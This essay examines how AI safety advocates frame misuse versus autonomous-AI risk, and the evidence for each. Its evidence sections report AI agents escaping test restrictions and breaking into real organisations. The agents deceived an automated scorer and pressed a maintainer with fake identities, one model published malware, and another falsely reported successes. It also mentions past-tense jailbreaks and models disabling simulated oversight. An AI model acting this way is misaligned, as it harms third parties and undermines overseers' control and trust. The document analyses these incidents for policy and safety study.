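# Misuse or autonomous AI: how safety advocates choose which danger to present

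## What are the two framings, and how does the nuclear comparison bear on them?

AI safety advocates try to persuade governments, companies and the public that advanced artificial intelligence could do very serious harm, and that someone should act before it does. They include researchers, charities, campaign groups and some of the people who run AI companies. Many of them worry about more than one kind of harm, so they have to decide which to put first when they write an open letter or meet a legislator. They choose between two framings: people using AI as a tool to hurt other people, and AI systems doing things that nobody asked for and nobody can easily stop.

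Scholars of political communication call this sort of choice framing. Robert Entman wrote in 1993 that "to frame is to select some aspects of a perceived reality" and to make them more prominent, as quoted in *Selection and Salience (Entman)*, a page hosted by Willamette University. A complete frame has four parts: a problem, a cause, a moral judgement and a remedy. In Entman's example, journalists reporting foreign news for Americans during the Cold War identified civil wars abroad as the problem, blamed communist rebels, condemned them as atheist aggressors and presented American support for the other side as the remedy.

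A frame can change minds without containing anything false. Entman (2015), in *Framing*, a Danish republication of the 1993 article, recounts an experiment in which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. When they described the options in terms of lives saved, 72 percent chose the programme certain to save 200. When they described the same programme as one in which 400 people would die, 22 percent chose it. Entman adds that what a frame leaves out can matter as much as what it includes. He also notes that a frame a researcher finds in a text may have no effect on its readers.

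### Who acts, what goes wrong, and what to do

In the misuse framing, the danger is people deliberately using AI to do harm, while in the autonomous-AI framing it is AI systems pursuing aims that their developers and users did not intend.

| | Misuse framing | Autonomous-AI framing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who acts? | A person, group or government with a harmful purpose | An AI system working with little human instruction |
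| What goes wrong? | Someone gets hold of a dangerous capability and turns it on others | The system pursues an unintended aim, and people may be unable to correct or stop it |
| What is the remedy? | Keep the capability from such people, block their requests, catch and punish them | Make the system's aims match what people want, restrict what it can do unsupervised, or hold off building it |

An AI model can have an aim that nobody gave it, as in the right-hand column, because developers do not write its behaviour line by line. They train it by adjusting it repeatedly until it scores well on some measure, and the measure may capture only part of what they wanted. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts with nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations, gives a small example. Researchers trained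 a game-playing agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It had learned to reach a location rather than to collect the coin, and nobody could have told the difference during training.

Misalignment is a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users want. The word "aim" here need not imply feelings or a mind. Bengio and colleagues define the capabilities they worry about, including deception, only by a system's outputs and their effects, and take no position on whether any system is conscious.

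The two framings also differ in how well they fit the stories people already tell about blame. *Developing Causal Stories*, a chapter on policy design, lists the political scientist Deborah Stone's four types of such stories: accidental, intentional, mechanical and inadvertent. In an intentional story, a person or group knowingly causes the harm. In an accidental one, such as one about a flood, nobody is at fault. Misuse is an intentional story. Autonomous AI falls between the two, since no human wanted the outcome but a company chose to build the system.

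### Misuse, accident and structure

The distinction between misuse and other AI risks predates the current campaigns. By 2019 most writers on AI policy sorted the risks into misuse, where people use AI unethically and often maliciously, and accident, where a system behaves in ways nobody intended. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, thought these two categories missed a great deal because they cover only the last step before the harm, when a person misuses the technology or a system fails. They added a third category, structural risk, meaning harm that arises from competition, incentives or institutions without a single malicious user or faulty system.

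Zwetsloot and Dafoe's best illustration is a crash in early 2018, when an Uber self-driving car killed someone. Commentators first blamed the car's vision software, but investigators later found that it had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched the brake off because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look bad next to competitors' cars. At the time, Uber's new chief executive was reportedly considering cutting the project. Workplace pressure therefore largely explains what looked like a technical accident. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare such cases to an avalanche, where asking how the slope became so steep may be more useful than asking which event set it off.

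The autonomous-AI framing belongs mostly under "accident" in this scheme, though that term understates the danger. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's typical example of an accident is a self-driving car that misreads its surroundings. Unlike a car that has crashed, the system feared in the autonomous-AI framing keeps working towards its unintended aim while people try to correct it.

Bengio and colleagues use three similar headings: malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. They place loss of control under malfunctions, alongside ordinary unreliability such as invented facts and faulty code. They reserve the term for scenarios in which systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. This would require a system with sufficient capabilities, a tendency to use them harmfully, and a setting that gives it the opportunity. Systemic risks include the effects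 of widespread use, such as lost jobs and weakened critical thinking, so the heading differs somewhat from Zwetsloot and Dafoe's third category. Bengio and colleagues treat competition between developers mainly as an obstacle to managing risk. They add that their categories are neither exhaustive nor mutually exclusive.

### The comparison with nuclear weapons

Advocates have compared AI to nuclear weapons from early on. The best-known example is the *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence that the non-profit Center for AI Safety released on 30 May 2023: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside ..." The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

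Of Entman's four parts, the sentence has a problem (extinction) and a vague remedy (make it a global priority), but no cause. Readers can imagine the cause as a terrorist with an engineered virus, a war between states armed with AI, or a superintelligence (AI that greatly outperforms humans at nearly all intellectual tasks) that nobody can switch off. The two comparisons also differ in cause, since a pandemic can begin without anyone's decision, while a nuclear war ordinarily requires one. The organisers wrote that people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that a short statement might open up discussion. Leaving out the cause probably also made it easier for people with different fears to sign.

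Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, described the danger in more than one way. According to Bova, in *Read This Terrifying One-Sentence Statement About AI's Threat to Humanity*, he told CBS MoneyWatch that there were "numerous pathways" to disaster, including a form of misuse in which people use AI to create bioweapons deadlier than natural pandemics. In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), he counted malicious use among the "immediate" risks and treated the possibility that future AIs could threaten human existence as a further problem. The release's headline put the risk "on Scale with Nuclear War", which goes beyond the statement people signed, since they endorsed a claim about priorities and did not estimate the size of the risk.

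The nuclear comparison appears to favour the misuse framing. A warhead has no aims and does nothing until someone with authority orders its use or someone without authority gets hold of it, and governments have built much of their protection around those human decisions. Deterrence discourages a leader from ordering an attack by making retaliation likely. Custody, which means guards, locks, codes and rules requiring two people to act together, keeps the weapon from anyone the state has not authorised. Non-proliferation limits how many governments ever face the decision. Zwetsloot and Dafoe write that the misuse view of AI directs attention to the motivations, incentives or access of a malicious individual. The nuclear measures match that list closely, since deterrence changes incentives while custody and non-proliferation restrict access. An advocate who likens AI to the bomb gives listeners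 a danger they already accept and remedies they have already heard of.

Even so, AI resembles nuclear weapons only loosely. AI has everyday uses that warheads lack. Bengio and colleagues estimate that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems each week, and any safeguard has to allow nearly all of them access. Bombs also depend on scarce material that inspectors can count, whereas a developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, cannot recall them.

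The nuclear comparison has more serious problems when the danger is a system that might act by itself. Deterrence works only if the opponent has something to lose and the other side knows roughly what it is. Nobody knows how to threaten a misaligned system, or whether a threat would affect its behavior. Locks and guards keep intruders out, but here the danger comes from the system inside, which may be better than its keepers at finding gaps in security. Non-proliferation assumes that some owners are safer than others. If even the most careful laboratory can lose control of its own system, having fewer owners reduces the chances of disaster but doesn't make any of them safe.

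Part of the comparison still holds if advocates apply it to the people who build AI systems rather than the people who use them. People decide whether to train a system, what to connect it to and what permissions to give it, and treaties and inspections can cover those decisions as they cover decisions to enrich uranium. Hendrycks used the comparison this way in 2023, when he pointed to international cooperation on nuclear war and asked for the same effort on future AI systems. Advocates who use it this way are asking whether anyone should build a dangerous system, rather than how to keep it from malicious users.

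Nuclear weapons have also created danger without anyone intending harm. In January 1961 an American B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs, neither of which detonated. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that it was a false alarm. The danger can also be structural. Zwetsloot and Dafoe describe how AI that could locate hidden missiles and submarines might make a state fear for its ability to retaliate, and push even a defensively minded government to escalate first in a crisis.

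An advocate who prefers the autonomous-AI framing can therefore also cite nuclear history as evidence that a catastrophe can happen without malice. But the faulty satellites did not respond to Petrov's doubts by producing new evidence to overcome them, and nuclear history has no counterpart to a system that might adapt to the people trying to correct it.

### Four cases near the line

The standard misuse case is a terrorist who asks a chatbot for help with a biological weapon. The harmful purpose comes from a human, and the obvious remedies are to refuse the request and find the terrorist. If the chatbot answers, there is also a technical failure, because its developer trained it not to. Bengio and colleagues note that simply putting a harmful request in the past tense can get around that training. Better control of the model's behaviour would help here, although nobody would say the chatbot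 had gone rogue.

Suppose a company tests an AI agent, a system that uses tools to carry out many steps towards a task with little human instruction, and tells it to get the highest score it can. The agent breaks into another firm's computers to get information about the scoring. Nobody wanted the break-in, so the case falls under the autonomous-AI framing. But the agent was pursuing the goal it had been given, by means no one had thought to rule out, and needed no secret long-term plan. To the other firm, the break-in looks like any other cyberattack, and a critic could fairly call it negligence by whoever set up the test.

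The third case is a ruler who uses obedient AI to seize power. By the definitions above this is misuse, because the AI did what its user wanted. Making AI more reliably obedient would make matters worse. It is not loss of control in Bengio and colleagues' sense, because the ruler still has control, but no one else can direct or stop the system, which for them is much the same. The label depends on whose wishes count. Bengio and colleagues allow that misalignment may mean conflict with the intentions of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole, and by the last of these standards the ruler's AI is badly misaligned. The nuclear remedies also do poorly here, since custody assumes that the state can be trusted with the weapons.

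Resistance to shutdown, which seems the clearest example of autonomous AI, can also come from human instructions. A system may resist because it picked up an unintended goal in training that it cannot achieve if someone turns it off. But somebody may also have told it to resist, out of malice or, as Bengio and colleagues suggest, from a belief that humans should have less control over AI. They also describe laboratory tests in which models disabled simulated oversight, partly because researchers had given them a goal and told them to achieve it "at all costs".

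The two framings differ in where the harmful aim came from. Behaviour alone does not always reveal this, so an advocate can often choose how to describe the same event.

### Which danger is greater, and which is better to talk about

People who argue over the two framings often conflate two questions. The first is whether misuse or autonomous AI is the greater danger, which depends on how likely each is, how bad and how soon. The second is which danger an advocate should talk about to be heard or to get a law passed. One writer in HSToday, a homeland-security publication, keeps the questions separate, observing that problems of control are less prominent than bad actors in discussions of risk but arguing that they could be equally or more dangerous.

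The danger an advocate presents first need not be the one they consider worse. Someone who thinks loss of control is by far the worse danger might still open with misuse by terrorists, because listeners already believe terrorists are a threat. Someone who expects misuse to do the most damage this decade might open with autonomous AI, because few people are working on it, while police and security agencies already have good reason to work on misuse.

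Polls can show which message people find believable, but they are almost no help in judging which danger is larger. Experiments on AI models are more relevant to that question, though they don't show how a senator will react to hearing about them. Bengio and colleagues report that some experts consider loss of control implausible, while others think it could end in human extinction. They attribute the dispute to disagreements about what future systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave and where people will deploy them.

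## What evidence can each framing point to?

An example supports the misuse framing if it shows AI giving someone with a harmful purpose help that they could not easily have found elsewhere. Evidence for the autonomous-AI framing has to show an unwanted aim that came from the system rather than from a person. Until 2025, advocates of both framings relied mostly on forecasts, written tests of AI models and small laboratory demonstrations. They now have better evidence, though much of it comes from AI companies' reports on their own products.

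### Novices in a laboratory

Testing whether a chatbot would help an amateur make a biological weapon would be unethical, so Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran a safe approximation in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, eight weeks in a working laboratory in Massachusetts. The participants attempted five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus that does not normally cause disease. Seventy-seven participants, chosen at random, could use the internet and the leading language models of mid-2025, with the safety filters switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. The only teaching was safety training and a four-hour course on using language models.

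On the main measure, completing the three central tasks, four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2 percent), against five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent), a difference well within chance. The AI group did somewhat better at growing cells (68.8 percent succeeded, against 55.3 percent), and more of its members reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. After seeing these results, Hong and colleagues pooled the data from all the tasks and estimated that AI makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind. The 95 percent interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could slightly reduce the chance of success or more than double it.

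This trial is easy to overstate in either direction. It does not show that AI makes no difference, because too few people finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8 percent of the internet group and 40.4 percent of the AI group to complete the central tasks. At the rates they saw, they had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. But the figure of 1.4 applies to separate laboratory tasks, and participants did not have to obtain dangerous materials, set up the laboratory or join the steps into one project.

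I find the gap between written tests and laboratory work the most useful evidence for the misuse debate. Language models outperform experts on some biology tests, yet both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. The models often gave wrong answers when the task was to choose DNA fragments, and people who used them more did no better at growing cells. Hong and colleagues suggest that a novice may not know enough to recognise a bad answer or ask the right follow-up question. A trained biologist would have less trouble with this, so amateurs may not be the greatest concern.

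### Did the bioweapon warnings come too early?

In July 2023 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told a US Senate subcommittee that within two or three years AI might enable many more people to carry out large-scale biological attacks. The public evidence at the time was thin. Most studies with human participants tested planning or looking up information, and the few with hands-on laboratory work were short or involved ten people at most. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) compared teams planning mock attacks with and without a chatbot and found no statistically significant difference in how workable the plans were.

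The 2025 trial strengthens the objection that the warnings went beyond the evidence. It took place two years after Amodei's testimony, with filters off, and did not find the large effect many people expected. Specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted that 27 percent of the AI group and 12 percent of the internet group would succeed, and both predictions were far too high.

I think the objection succeeds against the claim that chatbots had already put bioweapons within an amateur's reach. It is weaker against Amodei's warning, which was about future models. The participants used models from summer 2025, and got some of the newest only in the final weeks. Hong and colleagues point to later systems, built for biology, that make fewer errors in analysing genetic sequences, one of the tasks where their participants got stuck. They also expect people to get better at using AI, and warn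 against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. Newer models therefore make the trial less reassuring, but that does not show how great the danger is.

The developers' own statements need similar care. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices seeking biological weapons. This uncertainty is a reason for caution, but it does not show that the models can provide such help, and an advocate who says it does can easily be rebutted.

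### A spying campaign

Advocates can point to a real case of computer hacking with AI. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, published by Anthropic in November 2025, describes an operation that the company detected that September and attributed to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The operators used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against roughly 30 companies and government agencies, and got into a small number of them. They told the model it was working for a legitimate security firm. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work, with people making a few important decisions.

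The case counts as misuse even though the AI worked mostly alone, because the harmful purpose came from the operators. It has weaknesses as evidence. Anthropic released few technical details that outsiders could check, which some security researchers complained about. Claude also falsely reported successes, including login details that did not work, so the operators had to verify its results. A state-backed group already employs skilled hackers, so while the case shows that such a group found AI worth using, we don't know how much less it would have achieved with ordinary tools.

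### Agents that attacked real organisations during tests

The best-documented example of autonomous action looked like a crime at first. On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Hugging Face did not know whose agent it was, and according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, it had already reported the intrusion to law enforcement. Five days later OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent.

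OpenAI published a technical report on the incident in August. The company had been testing how well two models could exploit known software flaws. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use. The other, a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, did most of the damage. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. It meant the agents to work separately and without internet access, but many found ways around both restrictions. Between 11 and 13 July, they ran their own code on Hugging Face's production servers and copied four private code repositories.

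The main outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of these agents joined the attack. Most of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched took no part. But of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90 percent joined.

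Many of the agents on the board had tasks that nobody could solve in the way the instructions required. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that these made up 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the board. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce a correct answer for any task. But they assumed an automated scorer would read the record of their work and fail them for cheating, so they looked for ways to deceive it. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI ran no such check, and the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they already had.

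METR used AI to label the reasons that 100 agents gave, in their written reasoning, for joining during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
| --- | --- |
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
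| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Restarting the software they were supposed to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Learning about the scorer was the main reason for about 60 of the 100, while about 30 mainly wanted solutions or records. OpenAI puts more weight on the search for solutions and describes the agents as looking for answers online. METR concedes that the two motives were often hard to tell apart. The difference matters for the framing because studying the scorer in order to deceive it is closer to what people who fear loss of control have in mind than copying an answer, which is ordinary cheating.

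The attack prompted Anthropic to review its own records, and it published the findings on 30 July 2026 in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*. It found that in six of 141,006 test runs, Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems belonging to three organisations. The instructions said that the models had no internet access, but they did because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside testing firm.

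The three models responded differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that it had reached a real company, and carried on. Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public code library, and 15 real systems ran it. Early in that run, the model had reasoned that this would be wrong on the real internet, but then mistakenly concluded that it was in a simulation. An unreleased research model broke into one company's application, later worked out that the target was real, and stopped.

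The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, then had its own incident during a routine test in late July. AISI's *Incident Report* describes "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*, this happened in 10 of 122 runs. AISI counted 19 actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. Dunton (2026) reports in *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* that agents tried to put malicious code into an open-source project and created fake online identities to press its maintainer into approving it. The attempts failed, and AISI's technical paper, which Willison (2026) quotes, mentions no known real-world harm. Even so, Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that the behaviour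 was more severe than AISI had anticipated.

AISI's ten runs in 122 is about 8 percent, while Anthropic's six in 141,006 is about 0.004 percent. The two figures are not comparable because AISI deliberately gave its agents the open internet and included failed attempts in its count, while Anthropic searched a much broader set of runs for successful break-ins. Neither figure estimates how often an agent would do such things in an office.

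Advocates of the misuse framing can use these incidents too. OpenAI concludes that organisations should no longer assume a sophisticated attack needs continuous human direction. It expects criminals and other attackers to build groups of agents deliberately, and calls this "a credible near-term threat". If agents can break into a well-defended company while trying to pass a test, an attacker could presumably direct them to do the same. Such a break-in is probably better evidence of dangerous hacking ability than the 2025 spying campaign.

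### Does acting without permission show that a system has its own goals?

People who say that an AI system "has its own goals" can mean several things. They may mean only that it used forbidden means to do its assigned task. They may mean that training left it with an unwanted general tendency, such as getting a high score by any available route. Or they may mean that it has a lasting aim, separate from any task, and would resist attempts to change that aim.

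It is well established that the agents in the Hugging Face attack used forbidden means. Their instructions were to solve each task by one specified route, with a warning that any other would fail. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." METR searched a sample of 10 to 30 transcripts for agents that believed the attack was a legitimate part of their task and found none. This is evidence against an early interpretation in Fortune (2026) that the AI "didn't know it was hacking" and was just completing a task. That interpretation better fits much of what happened in Anthropic's tests, because those models had been given false information about where they were.

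There is also good evidence that training produced an unwanted tendency. OpenAI reviewed earlier training runs and found that agents had increasingly learned to cheat and to probe their surroundings for ways around obstacles, and had sometimes earned rewards for it. In May, agents began leaving each other messages while working on unrelated tasks they could not complete. OpenAI itself describes the July attack as "misaligned behavior in an outlier scenario".

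There is little evidence that the agents had a lasting, separate aim. They worked hard to deceive the automated scorer, but Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. The most active coordinator on the board seemed to lose interest in Hugging Face when it found no connection to the test. Some agents that lost their access reported it to the others or waited for it to return. In one case an agent proposed emailing a researcher to ask for data, but dropped the idea after another agent objected that this would be manipulative. The incident also was not loss of control as Bengio and colleagues define the term, because Hugging Face had shut the agents out by 13 July.

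A commenter on a forum copy of a post from the blog Planned Obsolescence suggests that the system was simply trying very hard to complete its task and found communication and concealment useful. This explains much of the behaviour, but it is harder to explain why agents volunteered for experiments that could ruin their own chances of success because the results might help others. METR offers some partial explanations. Many of the volunteers had already concluded that they would fail, so they had little to lose. OpenAI had also trained its agents to collaborate in some settings, and they may have continued to do so in a setting where nobody wanted it.

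Advocates may find the break-in itself less worrying than the agents' failure to report it to a human. In roughly 1,300 transcripts, METR found three to six agents that considered alerting a person, but none that alerted anyone. Some reasoned that it was not their job or that they had no way to reach anyone, and none looked for a way to do so.

### Were the set-ups to blame?

Others see the incidents as failures of security and management. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) uses OpenAI's own report to make this case against the company. On 27 June staff traced suspicious activity, including the use of an improvised message board, to agents in the same kind of test, and advised that the test could continue. On 5 July other staff found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal system. OpenAI took that system offline, made repairs and restarted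 the tests two days later. It did not detect the next round of suspicious activity until 19 July, almost a week after the attack on Hugging Face had ended.

Anthropic says it saw no evidence in its own incidents of a model pursuing a goal of its own. It considers them "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software and instructions around the model. The set-up may have contributed at AISI too. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the institute listed five possible factors, including that it had disabled some safeguards and had not told the agents what they were forbidden to do online.

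These failures explain how the agents could reach real organisations, but they explain less well why the agents attacked them, or why Opus 4.7 continued after recognising a real company. Researchers would have to change either the model or the set-up while holding the other fixed to separate their effects, and so far they have only partial comparisons of this kind. OpenAI reports that a model's tendency to break into infrastructure can fall more than a hundredfold when it runs with the software and instructions that ChatGPT customers get, which supports blaming the set-up. The contrast between Opus 4.7 and the research model that stopped is evidence for blaming the model, although Anthropic warns that its three incidents were not a controlled comparison.

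The two explanations overlap. Some of OpenAI's training tasks were broken and rewarded agents for finding illegitimate ways around the problem. A faulty training set-up is a common way for a model to acquire an unintended aim, as with the game-playing agent and its coin. Someone can therefore blame the attack on a misconfigured training task and still accept that the resulting model was misaligned.

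The people offering these explanations have interests as well. An AI company would rather the cause be a configuration problem, which it can fix in weeks, than a model that nobody fully understands. According to Pinsent Masons, some commentators asked whether the developers had staged the incidents to show off their products. That seems unlikely at Hugging Face, which went to the authorities before it knew that OpenAI was involved. On the other side, one of the METR and Redwood investigators called the attack "a major warning shot" in a post on Planned Obsolescence, and people who expect loss of control may be quicker to see signs of it.

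The evidence about motives has a further weakness. There was far too much material for three people to read, so METR had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, analyse most of it. The investigators found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. An agent's written reasoning may also be an incomplete guide to what drove its behaviour.

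The inquiry's terms excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, and whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. OpenAI has given its own explanation of how the behaviour arose in training, but no outsider has checked it. The Decoder reports that METR had already documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies. METR wants companies to log such cases and let independent researchers investigate the most serious, including the motives behind them and how training produced those motives. In July Anthropic was discussing with METR an outside review of its three incidents that would include access to all the transcripts.

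## Should advocates lead with misuse because it is easier to believe?

Dario Amodei's Senate testimony of 25 July 2023, *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (Amodei, 2023), sorted the dangers of AI by how soon he expected them. The short-term ones, such as bias and misinformation, were already in the news. In the medium term, two to three years away, people might misuse AI to cause large-scale destruction, above all through biology. In the long term, more autonomous systems might become hard to control and, at the extreme, could threaten humanity as a whole. He asked the senators to pay most attention to the medium-term danger of misuse.

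He explained that the long-term risks "might sound like science fiction", although he believed they were "at least potentially real". They were abstract and distant, which made them hard to approach as policy, so Anthropic thought it might be best to do so "indirectly by addressing more imminent risks that serve as practice for them". *Partial transcript of recent Senate hearing* records him mentioning in his spoken remarks that autonomous models might threaten humanity, then saying he wanted to focus on the medium term.

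The warning got the senators' attention, as the headline of The Star's *US senators express bipartisan alarm about AI, focusing on biological attack* (2023) shows. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Amodei Warns US Senators of AI-Powered Weapons* (2023) quoted Amodei's view that the medium term had the most "alarming combination of imminence and severity". It is hard to tell how much of the reaction was due to his choice of danger. Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023) lists the other witnesses as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has long warned about loss of control. Center for AI Policy's *Takeaways From July 25 Senate Judiciary Hearing* (2023) praised witnesses and senators for a substantive discussion of existential risks, meaning risks to humanity's survival. The Center is an advocacy group that wants such discussions, but its account suggests that the senators could handle the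 larger danger too.

### The case for leading with misuse

Terrorists are a familiar enemy, and politicians have worried before about what they might learn from a computer. Matsakis (2023), in *Why AI-assisted bioterrorism became a top concern for OpenAI and Anthropic*, describes how Senator Dianne Feinstein responded to the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing by trying to ban bomb recipes from the internet. A politician who remembers that debate can follow a warning about chatbots and bioweapons without learning how AI works. The warning spread quickly among people in power. By November 2023 Vice President Kamala Harris was speaking of "AI-formulated bioweapons that could endanger the lives of millions", two days after a White House executive order had called for safeguards on AI and dangerous biological materials. OpenAI and the RAND Corporation, a think tank, had raised concerns similar to Amodei's.

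Misuse may be easy for a senator to believe but harder for an expert the senator consults, because some of the people who knew most about biological weapons were sceptical. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who has interviewed former weapons scientists from the United States and the Soviet Union, told Matsakis that each step towards a weapon needs a different kind of specialist, with skills that come only from working in a laboratory. Matsakis found that AI researchers who wrote about the threat rarely mentioned such arguments. The 2025 trial with novices later gave the sceptics some support. Other specialists were worried. Rocco Casagrande, whose firm Anthropic had hired to spend more than 150 hours probing its chatbot for dangerous biological information, said the models had more scientific knowledge than he had expected.

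A second advantage is that governments already have people whose job is to stop terrorists and control weapons. In *HELP Subcommittee Written Testimony*, Inglesby asked another Senate subcommittee in November 2023 for a rapid assessment of whether the executive order dealt adequately with the worst biological risks. He also wanted developers of potentially dangerous models to test them for misuse, and an agency to audit the results. Congress knows how to handle requests like these. But the agency would also have had to report what new powers it needed, so existing institutions were not quite ready for AI. Familiar remedies also don't always work. Congress eventually outlawed sharing bomb instructions in narrow circumstances, but Matsakis writes that the law seems to have had little effect.

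The misuse argument also asks the listener to accept less about AI. Amodei's version has four steps:

1. Some stages of making a biological weapon need expertise that is not on Google or in textbooks.
2. The AI systems of 2023 could supply part of it, "incompletely and unreliably".
3. If progress continued, systems might supply all of it within two or three years.
4. Many more people would then be able to carry out a large attack.

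A senator can accept the misuse argument and still think that talk of machines with aims is nonsense. The autonomous-AI argument needs a further premise about what training does to a system, which experts dispute. But the misuse argument also has a disputed premise, that lack of knowledge is what holds attackers back. Researchers can at least test that premise in a laboratory.

In 2023 misuse also seemed nearer. Amodei wrote that most AI systems were "passive and merely converse with users", and placed the control problem somewhere beyond 2026. That order now looks doubtful. Agents have since attacked Hugging Face without anyone asking them to, while a mass biological attack remains a forecast. People have also misused AI for hacking, so autonomous AI is not clearly the nearer danger. But advocates who still lead with misuse because they expect it sooner need more recent evidence than a 2023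 forecast.

Amodei's last claim was that work on nearer risks would be practice for later ones, and his proposals partly support it. He asked for compulsory safety tests during a model's training and before its release, and for strict security wherever companies store their models. He accepted that such standards might slow AI development substantially and that this might be necessary. The tests could also measure whether autonomous systems were able to escape control, but he listed this as an addition, after bias and copyright, and gave misuse top priority. That ranking would make the tests for escape an obvious choice for a legislator who wanted to cut something from such a bill.

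Some people emphasise misuse because it is their main fear, not as a tactic. Inglesby directs a university centre on health security and has spent years trying to prevent a deliberate epidemic. Someone who finds bioterrorism likely and loss of control implausible is also being candid when they talk about bioterrorism. The objections that follow apply only to advocates who privately think another danger is worse.

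### Soares's reply

Nate Soares thinks many advocates lead with misuse because it is easier to believe, and that this is a mistake. He is the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants to stop companies building superintelligence. *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (Soares, 2025) describes a dinner with an elected official in late 2024 at which Soares urged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest remark any of them made was that future AIs might help Iranians work out how to build nuclear material. "My worries are much bigger than that," replied the official, who feared that AI systems would improve themselves until a superintelligence wiped humanity out, and thought this could begin in as little as three years.

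The dinner shows that an advocate can underestimate a listener who is already persuaded. But it is poor evidence that blunt speech persuades people, because the official held these views before anyone at the table had argued for them.

Soares has broader evidence from people who read *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky, before publication. The two approached about seven national security professionals for endorsements. Five gave strong praise, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. This is a striking result for a book with that title. But most elected officials declined to comment, and no member of Congress who praised the book privately would endorse it in public. The readers had also agreed to look at a whole book, which few people in a half-hour meeting will do, and there is no comparison with how the same seven people would have received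 a book about bioterrorism. Soares was asking for advance orders in the same post, so he had a reason to present the reception favourably, although he was open about how he had gathered the endorsements.

By "courage" he means saying plainly what you think the real problem is. This doesn't require an arrogant tone, which he accepts annoys people. An advocate can politely tell a senator that the two of them need not agree, offer to explain the reasoning another day, and meanwhile work with the senator wherever their interests overlap. His example of cowardice is an advocate whose pressing worry is superintelligence but who says that everyone can agree it would be bad if terrorists used AI to make bioweapons.

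In the comments, Soares split his case into separate claims, some better supported than others. The first is that the concern advocates substitute for their real one is often no easier to accept. One commenter had spent about a year at PauseAI, a campaign group, hoping to recruit people for any reason and persuade them about extinction later, much as people who become vegan for the environment often come to care about animals. The approach failed. Organisers of a Facebook group of 80,000 artists opposed to generative AI shared PauseAI's material but got no response, and media campaigns about copyright attracted little attention. The commenter now thinks the group should put extinction first in everything it does. This account is useful because the commenter had wanted the method to succeed, but it is limited evidence about misuse because copyright is a very different concern from bioterrorism.

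Soares also says that time spent on the lesser concern is time lost for the greater one. That must be true within a single meeting, but it matters less if the senator would not have agreed to a meeting about superintelligence at all.

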